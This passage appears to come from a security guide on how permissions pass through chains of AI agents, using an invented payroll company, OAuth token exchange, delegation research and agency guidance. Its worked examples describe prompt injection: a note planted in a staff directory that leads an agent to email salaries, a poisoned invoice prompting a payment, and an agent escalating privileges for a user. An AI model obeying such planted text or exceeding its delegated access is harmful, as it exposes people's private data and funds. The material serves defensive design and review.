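Using the requester's permissions stops the supervisor from reading other people's salaries, but it can still give an agent far more access than its task needs. If a payroll clerk asks the HR help agent for a phone number, the agent also gets the clerk's permission to read 5,000 salaries. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that passing on the requester's full authority breaks the principle of least privilege, while an agent limited to its own account may be unable to finish the work. Tallam therefore treats the requester's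 permission as necessary but not sufficient, which leads to the fourth rule.

### The intersection rule

Let A(0) be the requester's permissions, and let P(agent k) be the permissions the company has given to the k-th agent in the chain. The authority at step k is then:

A(k) = A(k − 1) ∩ P(agent k)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets, so A(k) ⊆ A(k − 1) and A(k) ⊆ P(agent k), where ⊆ means "is contained in". The chain's authority therefore stays within A(0) however long the chain gets, and no later agent can restore a permission that an earlier agent lacked.

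For the warehouse supervisor, the payroll chain works out as follows:

1. A(0) includes reading the staff directory and reading her own salary.
2. The HR help agent may read only the directory, so A(1) contains only that.
3. The payroll agent may read only salary records, so A(2) is empty.

This chain is safe but useless, because she can't even see her own salary. To fix this, the company could also let the HR help agent request the salary of whoever is asking. A(1) and A(2) would then both include her salary.

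The table compares the rules when all 5,000 employees can use the HR help agent. The last column shows how many salaries are at risk when a payroll clerk's run reads the note that the supervisor planted in the staff directory.

| Permissions that apply to the salary lookup | Person-record pairs reachable through the HR help agent | Salaries at risk in the clerk's run |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's | 64,988 | 5,000 |
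| Payroll agent's own, if its account can read every salary | 25,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Builder's | 25,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Intersection; HR help agent limited to the directory | 0 | 0 |
| Intersection; HR help agent may also request the asker's own salary | 5,000 | 1 |

That last column shows the intersection's main advantage over the requester's permissions. A clerk who needs a colleague's salary can still use the payroll agent directly, so limiting the HR help agent barely inconveniences the payroll staff. The same limit would help when an administrator starts the run, as in the ServiceNow test, because a weak first agent could no longer use a stronger agent's powers.

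The result depends on how narrowly the company sets each agent's permissions. If it lets the HR help agent request any salary, the intersection gives the same 64,988 pairs and 5,000 salaries at risk as the requester's permissions alone.

### What the rule costs

A scheduled run has no requester, so A(0) is missing and a strict version of the rule would block the run. If the software falls back on the agent's own account, it silently applies a different rule. A company can instead give each scheduled job its own starting account, such as one allowed to read due dates and email staff. The formula then works as before, with that account's permissions as A(0).

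Some services exist to do what the requester can't do directly. The email workflow sends from the company's address, which the warehouse supervisor has no permission to use, so a strict intersection of permissions would stop her from using the workflow. Hardy's compiler had the same problem because it had to record usage statistics in a directory where its users couldn't write.

A company can handle such cases by giving people permission to use a service without giving them access to the data behind it. Suppose employees may know the average pay for their grade but not each other's salaries. The company could let everyone request that average and have a fixed program calculate it using the program's own account. The program reads salaries that the employee can't, but returns only the average. Its designer still has to consider small groups, because in a grade with two people, each could work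 out the other's pay from the average.

The rule can also make answers incomplete. Tallam describes an analyst who asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. One liability appears only in a committee memo that the retrieval agent can't open. The system may return a partial summary but shouldn't present it as complete. A company that adopts the rule has to make its agents report when a refusal has left something out.

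### Token exchange, step by step

The OAuth 2.0 standard represents permission as a token, a piece of data (usually signed) that a program shows to a service. An *authorization server* issues tokens. Each token can specify the person it concerns, the service that should accept it and a *scope*, which lists what the holder may do.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another. A company could use it in the payroll chain like this:

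1. The warehouse supervisor signs in. The HR help agent receives a token that names her and allows two things: reading the directory and reading her own salary.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token". It adds an "actor token" that identifies the agent itself, names the payroll agent as the target and requests only the salary permission.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The subject token can contain a "may_act" entry naming who is allowed to act for her.
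4. The server issues a new token for the payroll agent. It still names the supervisor as the subject, but it names the HR help agent as the actor and leaves out the directory permission.
5. The payroll agent trades that token for another one, which it can use with the payroll system.
6. The payroll system checks the final token and returns only the supervisor's salary.

The main contents of the final token might be:

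```json
{
  "aud": "payroll-system",
  "sub": "warehouse-supervisor",
  "scope": "salary.read.own",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payroll-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "hr-help-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Here "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and the first "sub" is the person it concerns. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the "act" inside it identifies the previous one. The scope has been narrowed from "directory.read salary.read.own" to "salary.read.own". A real token would also include its issuer and expiry time. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts for a minute.

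On-behalf-of sign-in applies the same idea from the user's side. The user signs in once, and each service exchanges the token it received for one that lets it call the next system on her behalf.

If a program sends no actor token, the exchange gives it a token that names only the supervisor. The standard calls this impersonation because the payroll system can't distinguish the agent from the supervisor. The token still limits the agent to the supervisor's access, but the payroll system's records won't show that an agent made the request.

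### What the standard leaves to the implementer

Jones and colleagues define the messages for an exchange and leave most security decisions to whoever deploys it. A product can therefore follow the standard without enforcing the intersection rule. The implementer has to settle at least the following:

- Narrowing. A program may request a smaller scope, but nothing in the standard requires each exchange to reduce it.
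- The meaning of a scope. Each service defines its own, so "salary.read.own" protects colleagues' salaries only if the payroll system enforces the word "own".
- Who may make an exchange. If the server doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.
- Revocation. An exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the supervisor's first token doesn't automatically cancel those that came from it.
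- Work after the user has left. The server can issue a refresh token, which lets a program continue after the original credential has expired. A scheduled job could then keep using someone's access for a long time.

The final service also can't apply the whole chain's limits by reading the names in the token. Under the standard, it must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The payroll system can see that a request came through the HR help agent but isn't allowed to refuse it for that reason, so the authorization server has to apply that agent's limits when it issues the token.

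Combining several permissions in one request can also grant more than intended. If a program requests "read" and "send" for both the payroll system and the mail service, it is effectively asking to do both at each service, though it may only need to read from payroll and send through mail. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

### Checking the whole workflow

In May 2026, Tallam argued that authorization is a property of a whole workflow. A workflow can do something wrong even if every step passes its check, for three reasons. An agent may receive too much authority at a handoff. Two sources that a person is allowed to read separately may reveal something sensitive together. A permission may be valid when the work starts but not when it ends.

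A company can check permissions at the start of a workflow, each time an agent accesses data, or just before it delivers the answer. Checking only at the start is simple but misses later permission changes. Checking at each access catches them but may stop the work halfway. Checking before delivery keeps a forbidden answer from the requester, but the agents have already read the data. Tallam favours checking at each access.

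The paper sets out seven requirements but doesn't propose a complete system. The requirements include a separate identity for every agent, explicit limits on delegation, rules about which data may be combined, and a record that a reviewer can follow from the first request to the final result. Tallam found that none of the existing frameworks met all seven.

The direct evidence comes from three faults in one company's AI platform:

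- When a gateway failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace, it fell back to access across the whole system.
- A service told users they had entered a restricted workspace even when the step that restricted them had failed.
- An agent's software could present valid credentials even if it came from an unverified build.

Engineers fixed the first two cases by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed. Nobody had attacked the platform, so these cases show that ordinary errors can widen permissions. As Tallam acknowledges, they can't show how common such errors are.

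### Tokens for a single call

Another proposal ties a token to one call. Tallam describes "invocation-bound capability tokens", designed by Sunil Prakash, which combine an identity, a limited permission and a record of where that permission came from. Each handoff adds to the token but can't remove what is already there.

An older token format called macaroons works in a similar way. Surapani and colleagues explain that the calling agent can add conditions such as a task number, a time limit or a permitted recipient before it passes the token on. The HR help agent could add "employee 2731 only, one use" to a salary token, and the payroll agent couldn't remove that condition. This works only if the payroll system understands and enforces the condition.

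According to Tallam, Prakash's test software checked a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. The checking time suggests the mechanism is fast enough to use at every handoff. The tokens don't limit what an agent could reveal by combining several permitted results.

Limiting how many times a token can be used can matter more than setting an expiry time, because agents work quickly. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls a second with a token that lasts for a minute. If the company withdraws permission just after issuing the token, and the service checks only the expiry time, the agent could still make 3,000 calls. A limit of ten uses would stop it after ten calls. Tallam cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin in which counting uses reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold.

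### Delegation as relations in a graph

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a June paper by two Huawei researchers, keep delegation in a live graph instead of fixing it in a token. An agent may view a document only if both of these conditions hold:

- A chain of delegations connects the agent to a person who may view the document.
- The agent has an active session in an area of the company's systems that covers the document.

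The company can attach conditions to each delegation, such as an expiry time or a maximum number of further handoffs. When it removes a delegation or a session, later checks reflect the change, so it doesn't have to wait for a token to expire.

Ibrahim and Li prove that, if the company's existing permissions meet certain conditions, adding agents to the graph doesn't change what people can access. They also prove that an agent gets access only when it has both a suitable session and a chain back to someone with permission.

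But the proof doesn't establish that this person is the *requester*. Suppose a payroll clerk and the warehouse supervisor have both delegated to the same HR help agent, which has an active session covering payroll. Because the clerk may view every salary, the agent would pass the check for any of them, even when the supervisor asked. This is the confused deputy problem again. A company could avoid it by giving each requester's run a separate agent entry in the graph, with a delegation only from that requester.

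The system also doesn't define what counts as a narrower permission in every setting. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether "edit proposals" is narrower than "edit sales documents".

The researchers tested their design on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations, the median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds. With agents, the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without them, because some checks in the larger graphs were much slower. The design therefore looks practical at that scale, but the tests didn't use a real company's delegation history.

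### Limits on combinations of actions

The intersection rule doesn't stop an agent from combining two permitted actions in a harmful way. *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, adds a list of forbidden combinations. In the invented company, the list could pair "read a salary" with "send data outside the company". Once an agent had done either one, the software would block the other for the rest of the session.

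A gateway outside the model checks every action. At each handoff, it allows only the resources, types of action and classes of data that fall within the intersection of permissions. Each agent in the chain can add to the list of forbidden combinations, but none can remove anything from it. The gateway also tracks totals for the session, such as the number of irreversible actions.

The list can also include longer sequences. For example, an agent might read a salary, write it into a shared file and then send the file to a colleague. Even if the list doesn't forbid any pair of these steps, the gateway can block the last step if the full sequence is on the list.

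*Bounded Agents* includes tests with two public sets of attacks. For the first, the gateway received 1,054 attack cases in which an agent had already read some data:

| Setting | Data-stealing attacks that succeeded | Directly harmful actions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No gateway | 100% | 100% |
| Full list of forbidden combinations | 0% | 60.4% |
| One pair missing from the list | 39.9% | 82.0% |

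A single omission from the list let through almost 40% of the data-stealing attacks. The full list still left many directly harmful actions possible, because each required only one permitted step.

The second test inserted a call chosen by an attacker into the agent's run, as if the attacker had taken over the model. The gateway cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to 0%. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated data. This is strong evidence that a company can limit the damage without relying on the model to resist an attack, at least when it has a good list.

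The gateway also blocked useful work. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, the completion rate for users' tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving some of the blocked actions. An HR team might accept such a drop to protect salaries but not to protect the staff directory.

An attacker can still read data in one session and send it in another, because the gateway starts a new history for each session. The tests also used artificial tasks, and the paper reports no results from a company using the system.

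### Are existing identity standards enough?

Researchers and standards bodies disagree about how much of this needs new technology. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members at the US standards agency, presents many agent security problems as the old mistakes of shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access. It recommends building on OAuth and other existing identity standards. Companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for particular services, but many of their agents don't use them.

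Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth is poorly suited to chains of agents because a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while an agent may choose new actions or call new agents during a run. Nested tokens can represent a chain, but they add work and still can't adapt when circumstances change. *Bounded Agents* argues more narrowly that token exchange can record a chain of agents but doesn't ensure that each handoff reduces their authority, and doesn't prevent harmful combinations.

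Two proposals to extend OAuth support part of this criticism. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, find no shared rules for preserving and validating a delegation path across several exchanges. They propose six methods, which differ in how much of the path each service can see. Both documents are drafts, so products may not support them.

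The two positions overlap. NIST also wants standards to develop, and points to work on "transaction tokens", which could help ensure that permissions narrow as agents delegate. *Bounded Agents* relies on existing systems to identify people and issue the initial permission.

In the payroll chain, the most important step is to pass the supervisor's identity to the payroll system, which can then refuse her requests for 4,999 other salaries. Existing standards can already do this, so a company can stop using the payroll manager's account without waiting for a new standard. It would need further controls to stop an agent from emailing a salary it was allowed to read.

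There is also less published support for attenuation in agent chains than the number of proposals suggests. In their September 2026 review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement as "a shared design intuition among a small number of early sources". The mathematics of the intersection is settled, but it is still unclear how to describe a task's limits precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for a person to understand.

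### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on practical guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project in February and invited comments until 2 April. The project would focus on agents inside companies, where an organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

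The plan is to build example systems from commercial products and publish a guide to setting them up. The standards under consideration include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives running software its own verifiable identity. Booth and colleagues also asked how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how an agent should prove that it is acting for someone, and who may see an answer that combines data from several sources. The newer research tries to answer these questions.

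NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments it received and a website for project materials, and it now accepts feedback continuously. The page still describes the project as a potential one and doesn't list a finished guide, so companies can't yet use the project as a checklist for approving agents.

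### A valid token can permit the wrong action

A token can be genuine, current and narrow, and still permit something the requester never asked for. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a token that permits sending mail and doesn't mention Alice. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service will still accept the token.

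They propose testing whether everything the tokens and checks allow falls within what the user approved. In this case, the company could put the recipient and the content in the token, or have a gateway check both before the message reaches the mail service. It would also have to repeat the test when a tool changes, because a tool might keep the same name and settings but start forwarding data to an outside service, which the user never approved.

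Software can check a recipient's name more easily than the purpose of a request. Suppose a payroll clerk asks an agent to compare two salaries for a pay review. If planted text makes the agent open a third salary, the token may still be valid, because the clerk is allowed to read all of them. The second test in *Bounded Agents* showed the same difficulty, as 14 of the 18 attacks that got past its defense used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event.

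Some systems try to derive narrower limits from the request. Tallam describes one called PAuth, which works out the expected tool calls from the user's words and checks where the values in those calls came from. In its tests, PAuth completed every harmless task and warned of every injected attack. Surapani and colleagues caution that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may produce overly broad limits.

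Another option is to ask the user to approve the exact action. In *Bounded Agents*, an approval for a high-impact action can be used only once, and only for that action, target and set of details, so an agent couldn't use approval for one payment to make a different one. Frequent requests would weaken this protection. NIST warns that people who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" without thinking.

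Agents that each stay within their own limits can also exceed a shared limit together, as the service agents in *EAIR* did with compensation. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record to prevent this. If a user wants one item and two agents may each buy it, the first agent reserves the purchase in the record before making it, so the second can't buy the item too. If a purchase request times out, the record has to keep the reservation until someone confirms whether the purchase went through.

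### Data can travel on as text

The intersection limits what an agent may request, but the agent receives the data as ordinary text. Once the payroll agent returns a salary, the token that protected it in the payroll system no longer does, and the HR help agent can repeat the salary in an answer, save it in memory or include it in a message to another agent.

Cancelling a token doesn't take back data an agent has already retrieved. According to Zhou and Zhang, a company can block future reads by withdrawing access, but it needs other controls for data the agent has stored, and it can't recall data that has reached another person. If a payroll clerk changes jobs, for example, ending her access to the payroll system won't remove the salaries an agent has already saved to its memory.

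The safest control is for the payroll system itself to leave out anything the requester isn't allowed to see, so the agent has no restricted data to repeat. This goes a step further than the *EAIR* repair.

Sometimes an agent has to read data that it may share with only some people. *Information-flow control* attaches a label to the data and checks that label wherever the data might leave the system. A salary could carry the label "warehouse supervisor and payroll staff only", and the email workflow would not send it to anyone else. CaMeL and Fides, two systems that Zhou and Zhang review, track such restrictions while an agent works and check them when it calls a tool.

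The label has to stay with the information through every summary and handoff. If the HR help agent turns a salary into "she earns slightly more than her manager", that sentence must still be labeled as coming from restricted data when it reaches the email workflow, even though it contains no figure.

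## What should a reviewer check before approving a chain?

A reviewer can approve a chain of agents if everyone who can start it is already entitled to everything they could get through it, or if the data's owner has accepted the extra access. Controls exist for every handoff, but builders may not have turned them on, so the reviewer has to check how that particular chain is set up.

### The review, step by step

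1. List who can use the agent and who can edit it, including people who come in through groups, links and chat channels.
2. List every agent and workflow it can call, and every one that can call it. Do the same for each new name until no more appear.
3. Record whose credentials act at each stop.
4. Compute reach for the least privileged requester, by following the chain from that person to the final systems.
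5. Mark where outside text enters the chain and where data can leave it.
6. Compare the requester's reach with what that person may see and do without the agent.
7. Approve the chain, narrow it or refuse it.

A reviewer should check who can use each agent, which other agents can call it, and who can edit it. Calling agents usually increase the number of people who can reach an agent, because anyone who can use a calling agent can send requests through it. Editors matter because they can add a connection after the review.

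The best test of a fixed account, such as the builder's, is the requester with the fewest permissions. Everyone gets the same access through that account, so this person gains the most. In some companies, no one person has the fewest permissions. A contractor might be able to open project files but not the staff directory, while a warehouse worker can open only the directory. The reviewer then needs to work out the gain separately for each group whose permissions differ.

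A chain that follows instructions planted in outside text does so with the permissions of whoever starts the run, so the reviewer should also compute its reach for the most privileged person allowed to start it.

### What counts as evidence

A reviewer can answer many of these questions from a configuration export, which is a file of an agent's settings. If a platform can't provide the evidence, the reviewer can assume the worst case that the known settings allow.

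| Question | Evidence that settles it | If the platform can't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use or edit the agent? | Exported sharing settings, with the current members of each group | Assume the whole company, or the whole internet if there is no sign-in |
| What can it call? | Its exported connections and the permissions of the account it runs under | Assume every agent in the same environment |
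| What can call it? | The exported connections of all the other agents | Turn incoming connections off, or assume every agent in the environment |
| Whose credentials act? | The final system's log of a test request | Assume an account that can do everything the tool can request |
| Where does outside text enter? | A list of the agent's sources and of who can write to each | Assume outsiders can write to them |
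| Where can data leave? | The list of tools that send, publish or share | Assume that anything the agent reads can leave |

These assumptions will sometimes block a safe chain. The builder can often fix that by producing the missing export or turning off a connection nobody needs.

A reviewer can use a test account to check whether the settings work as described. The reviewer could add a fictional employee to the payroll system with a salary of 12,345, sign in as an ordinary employee and ask the HR help agent what the fictional one earns. If the agent gives the salary, the chain exposes salaries, even if the settings screen indicates otherwise. The reviewer should read the answers instead of searching them for "12,345", because the agent might write "just over 12,000".

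A refusal is harder to interpret, because it could come from the model or from the payroll system. If the payroll system's log contains a rejected request from the test account, the permission check works. If the log contains no request, the model never tried the lookup, and the permission check is still untested. The reviewer should then run the salary tool without the model, if the platform allows it.

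A reviewer can compare the logs on both sides of each call to find where the requester's identity gets lost. The HR help agent's log, the payroll agent's log and the payroll system's log should all record the same requester. If the supervisor's name appears in the first two and the payroll manager's in the third, the salary tool is running on the manager's account.

A reviewer needs handoff records written by ordinary software, because the agents' own accounts of a handoff are poor evidence. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested whether teams of agents kept track of where a request came from and which permission governed it. The full record of the source survived in only 178 of 840 runs (21%), and at least one agent made an attribution error in 676 runs.

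Existing access-review tools cover part of this work. Ping Identity's *Agent Governance*, a guide to one such product, describes how a reviewer can see an agent's properties, permissions and past activity, then certify the access, revoke it or allow an exception. The guide doesn't describe a way to see which agents call which, so the reviewer would have to map those connections from exported data.

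If another company runs the called agent, the reviewer may not get its settings or logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises companies to recognise the limits of what they can control alone. The reviewer can treat the other company's agent as a source of outside text and a point where data leaves the reviewer's own company.

### The payroll chain under review

Suppose the payroll clerk asks for approval to connect the HR help agent to the payroll agent and the email workflow. Employees can write notes in their own staff directory entries, and the payroll agent checks only which agent is calling.

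| Step | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users and editors | All 5,000 employees can use the HR help agent, and the clerk can edit it. The 12 payroll staff can use the payroll agent. | Exported sharing settings and group lists |
| Connections | The HR help agent can call the payroll agent and the email workflow. No other agent calls any of the three. | Exports from every agent in the environment |
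| Credentials | Salary lookups use the payroll manager's account. Emails use the company's address. | Payroll and mail logs of a test request |
| Reach of the warehouse supervisor | 5,000 directory entries, 5,000 salaries and email to any address | The graph, confirmed with the fictional employee |
| Outside text and exits | Any employee can write a directory note. The workflow can send data anywhere. | Directory permissions and the workflow's settings |
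| Comparison with entitlement | She can read 4,999 salaries too many. Nobody has decided whether she may send email as the company. | Payroll system's permission list and the mail system's owner |

The reviewer can't approve this chain as it stands, but should look for a narrower version instead of refusing it outright. The clerk's aim is reasonable, and employees are allowed to see their own pay.

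### Three repairs and their costs

The payroll agent could check that the requester is one of the 12 payroll staff. Alternatively, the company could remove the connection or replace it with a new salary lookup that takes no employee number and returns only the record of the person who signed in.

| Repair | Person-record pairs reachable through the HR help agent | Salaries a planted note could expose in one clerk's run | What people lose |
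|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000,000 | 5,000 | Nothing |
| Check for the 12 payroll staff | 60,000 | 5,000 | Other employees can't ask about their own pay |
| Remove the connection | 0 | 0 | Nobody can ask the HR help agent about pay |
| Return only the requester's own salary | 5,000 | 1 | Payroll staff must use the payroll agent to look up colleagues |

The own-salary lookup is the best fit but takes the most work, because someone has to build it and the employee's sign-in has to pass through the handoff. If the sign-in is lost, the lookup must fail rather than use the manager's account. Switching the existing salary tool to end-user credentials would be easier, but a planted note could still expose all 5,000 salaries during a clerk's run.

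With the lookup, a planted note could expose only one salary per run, but a different one for each user. If the warehouse supervisor's note tells the agent to email her the user's salary, she could collect the pay of every colleague whose run reads the note, up to 4,999 people. The email workflow therefore needs fixing too.

The simplest safeguard is to have software fill in the requester's own work address as the recipient, so the model can't choose one. An employee who wants to send proof of income to a mortgage lender would then have to forward the email herself.

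The reviewer could have the payroll connection removed today and approve the own-salary lookup once it passes the test with the fictional employee.

Besides expiry times and limits on further handoffs, Ibrahim and Li describe delegations that need approval from several people. *Bounded Agents* proposes six ceilings for a session, on the number of handoffs, the total damage possible, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains and computing cost. These ceilings apply from the start of the session, and agents can't change them. They can only get lower along the chain. Such limits reduce the damage when a sound design goes wrong, but they don't fix a tool that runs on the wrong account. A chain that expires on Friday still exposes 4,999 salaries to the supervisor until then.

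A reviewer is right to refuse a chain when its purpose requires data that its users aren't allowed to see. If the clerk wanted employees to compare their pay with named colleagues' pay, changing the credentials would not help. Whoever is responsible for the salary data would have to decide whether employees may see it.

### What the six cybersecurity agencies recommend

The broadest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two US agencies and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May.

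The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this guidance would rule out the payroll agent even with its original 12 users, because salaries are sensitive. But the agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

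The clearest example of a chain is hypothetical. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

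Several of the recommendations apply directly to a review:

- Keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that aren't listed.
- Give each agent a separate function and put strict controls on the handoffs between them.
- Check permissions at each request, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.
- Forbid agents to start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
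- Keep a unified audit log of all exchanges between agents.

For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring agreement from several agents as well as a person. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all read the same planted text, or if none of them can identify who made the request.

The agencies warn that analysing components one at a time isn't enough, and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for studying a system as a whole. They don't explain how to calculate what one person can reach through a chain, so a company could follow their advice on registries and logs and still miss that a warehouse supervisor can read every salary.

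### What OWASP and AWS add

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, includes "identity and privilege abuse". OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and it says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on this one (OWASP, 2025).

Snyk's training lesson *Identity and privilege abuse* describes an invented company where a data scientist is allowed to use only a low-privilege charting agent. He tells it to ask an operations agent for a temporary cloud role. The operations agent trusts any internal message, so it creates the role and sends back the credentials, which he uses to open the HR database. Snyk recommends checking the original requester at every privileged action and flagging requests for powerful credentials from low-privilege agents. A reviewer could search the graph for the same pattern before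 launch.

OWASP also promotes "least agency" in its list, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a bounded task. This goes beyond limiting its permissions. In the payroll chain, the company could put a "show my pay" button in the chat window, so that only the employee, not the model, can start the lookup.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* sorts agents into public, internal operational and privileged zones and gives each agent an explicit list of permitted callers. AWS warns against trusting an agent just because it is internal. At the payroll company, the HR help agent would be in the internal operational zone and the payroll agent in the privileged zone, so the clerk's connection would need permission to cross between them.

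A list of callers can't protect the salaries by itself, because it doesn't check who made the original request. In a separate post, AWS recommends passing the user's authorization through the agent so that the systems behind it can enforce access.

AWS and the six agencies differ most on sensitive work. The agencies advise against giving it to agents at all, while AWS describes how to run it with approvals. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests, as a starting point, letting read-only operations proceed without approval, which is risky for a payroll chain. A salary lookup is read-only, so the supervisor could read all 5,000 salaries without anyone reviewing a request. A company should also classify reads by how sensitive the data is.

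AWS warns in a security post that authorization can silently expand over several handoffs, even with role-based permissions in place. But none of the security practices listed in AWS's *Appendix A* is specifically about adding up what a requester can reach through a whole chain.

### Human approval during a run

A chain can pause until a person approves an action. The approver needs the authority to allow the action, which the requester often lacks. In an AWS example, an HR assistant reads an employee's leave balance automatically but asks for confirmation before booking leave. This protects the employee from a mistaken booking. But if a supervisor asked for a colleague's pay, the same step would let her approve her own request, so someone in payroll would have to approve it instead.

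The approver also has to see what will happen. "Send the requested summary?" could describe almost anything. A useful request in the unrepaired payroll chain would contain details like these:

- **Requester:** the warehouse supervisor, according to her sign-in
- **Path:** HR help agent, then email workflow
- **Action:** send one email to a named private address
- **Contents:** the full text, including the salary of employee 2731
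- **Source:** the payroll system, through the payroll manager's account
- **Valid for:** this email only, for ten minutes

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends also showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. That reasoning can mislead the reviewer. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* describes an OWASP scenario in which an agent reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to an attacker. A finance manager trusts the agent's explanation and approves the payment without checking. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* (2026), an unsigned guide for practitioners, therefore recommends showing the actual values in the call instead of a model's paraphrase.

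Approving the first step of a chain doesn't cover the later ones. When a payroll clerk approves the HR help agent's call to the payroll agent, nobody yet knows what the payroll agent will return or where the HR help agent will send it. By the later steps, the request may also have lost some of its context, as Surapani and colleagues note.

Conditions can also change during the run. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a chain of delegation from a user to agent A, then to B, then to C. If a security problem appears elsewhere in the chain, C's credential can remain valid even though the action may no longer be appropriate. The software should therefore check again just before the final action, and ask for new approval if the recipient, contents or other important details have changed.

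Asking for approval at every step leads to the careless clicking that NIST warns about. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Two independent reviewers, each with a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, would both miss it about three-quarters of the time.

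Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and payroll staff might take more care with real salaries. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on frequent prompts. The automated check missed 11% of the commands, so it can't replace a payroll system that refuses unauthorised lookups. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

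A company can keep approvals rare by requiring them only for actions that its permission rules can't settle. AWS recommends using fixed rules to determine which actions need approval, rather than a model exposed to the same untrusted text as the agent. The six agencies likewise want system designers or operators to make that decision.

For routine actions, AWS allows standing approvals if they are narrow and the company can revoke them. "Email this employee's payslip to her work address" would be narrow enough, but "send any email" would remove human oversight from every email the agent sends. If nobody responds to an approval request in time, the usual safe default is to block the action.

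### Reviewing thousands of agents

An obvious objection to these checks is that they take too long. If a company has 3,000 agents and a full review takes half a day, one person would need 1,500 working days, or nearly seven years, to review them all, and most of the agents would have changed by then.

The number of possible chains also grows much faster than the number of agents. If a request can pass through four layers of ten agents, and each agent can call all ten in the next layer, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible chains. But there are only 40 agents and 300 connections, so a reviewer should record those and use software to trace the chains.

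The quickest way to find the dangerous ones is to start from sensitive data and work backwards. For salaries, software would:

1. List the accounts that can read salary records.
2. List the agents and workflows that can use those accounts, including through end-user credentials.
3. Add every agent and workflow that can call them, and repeat until the list stops growing.
4. List the people who can start anything on the list, and the people whose text it reads.

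If the map is complete, an agent that never appears on this list can't reach a salary. The company can repeat the search for its other sensitive data and for powerful actions such as payments. It can then sort the chains by how much attention they need:

| Type of review | Which chains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Every user may already see all the data, and the chain can't send or change anything | The HR help agent with only the staff directory |
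| Short review with a test account | Every tool uses end-user credentials, and the chain can't send or change anything | An agent that searches the user's own SharePoint files |
| Full review | Anything else, including any chain with an unknown connection or credential | The HR help agent connected to the payroll agent |

A reviewer who sorts chains by autonomy alone would miss some of the worst cases. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) describes an AWS scheme with four categories, from no agency to full agency. The lowest covers read-only operations that a person starts and that follow a fixed path. A workflow that returned any salary to any employee would fit that description, although it would expose 25,000,000 person-record pairs. The scheme is more useful for deciding how closely to supervise an agent's actions.

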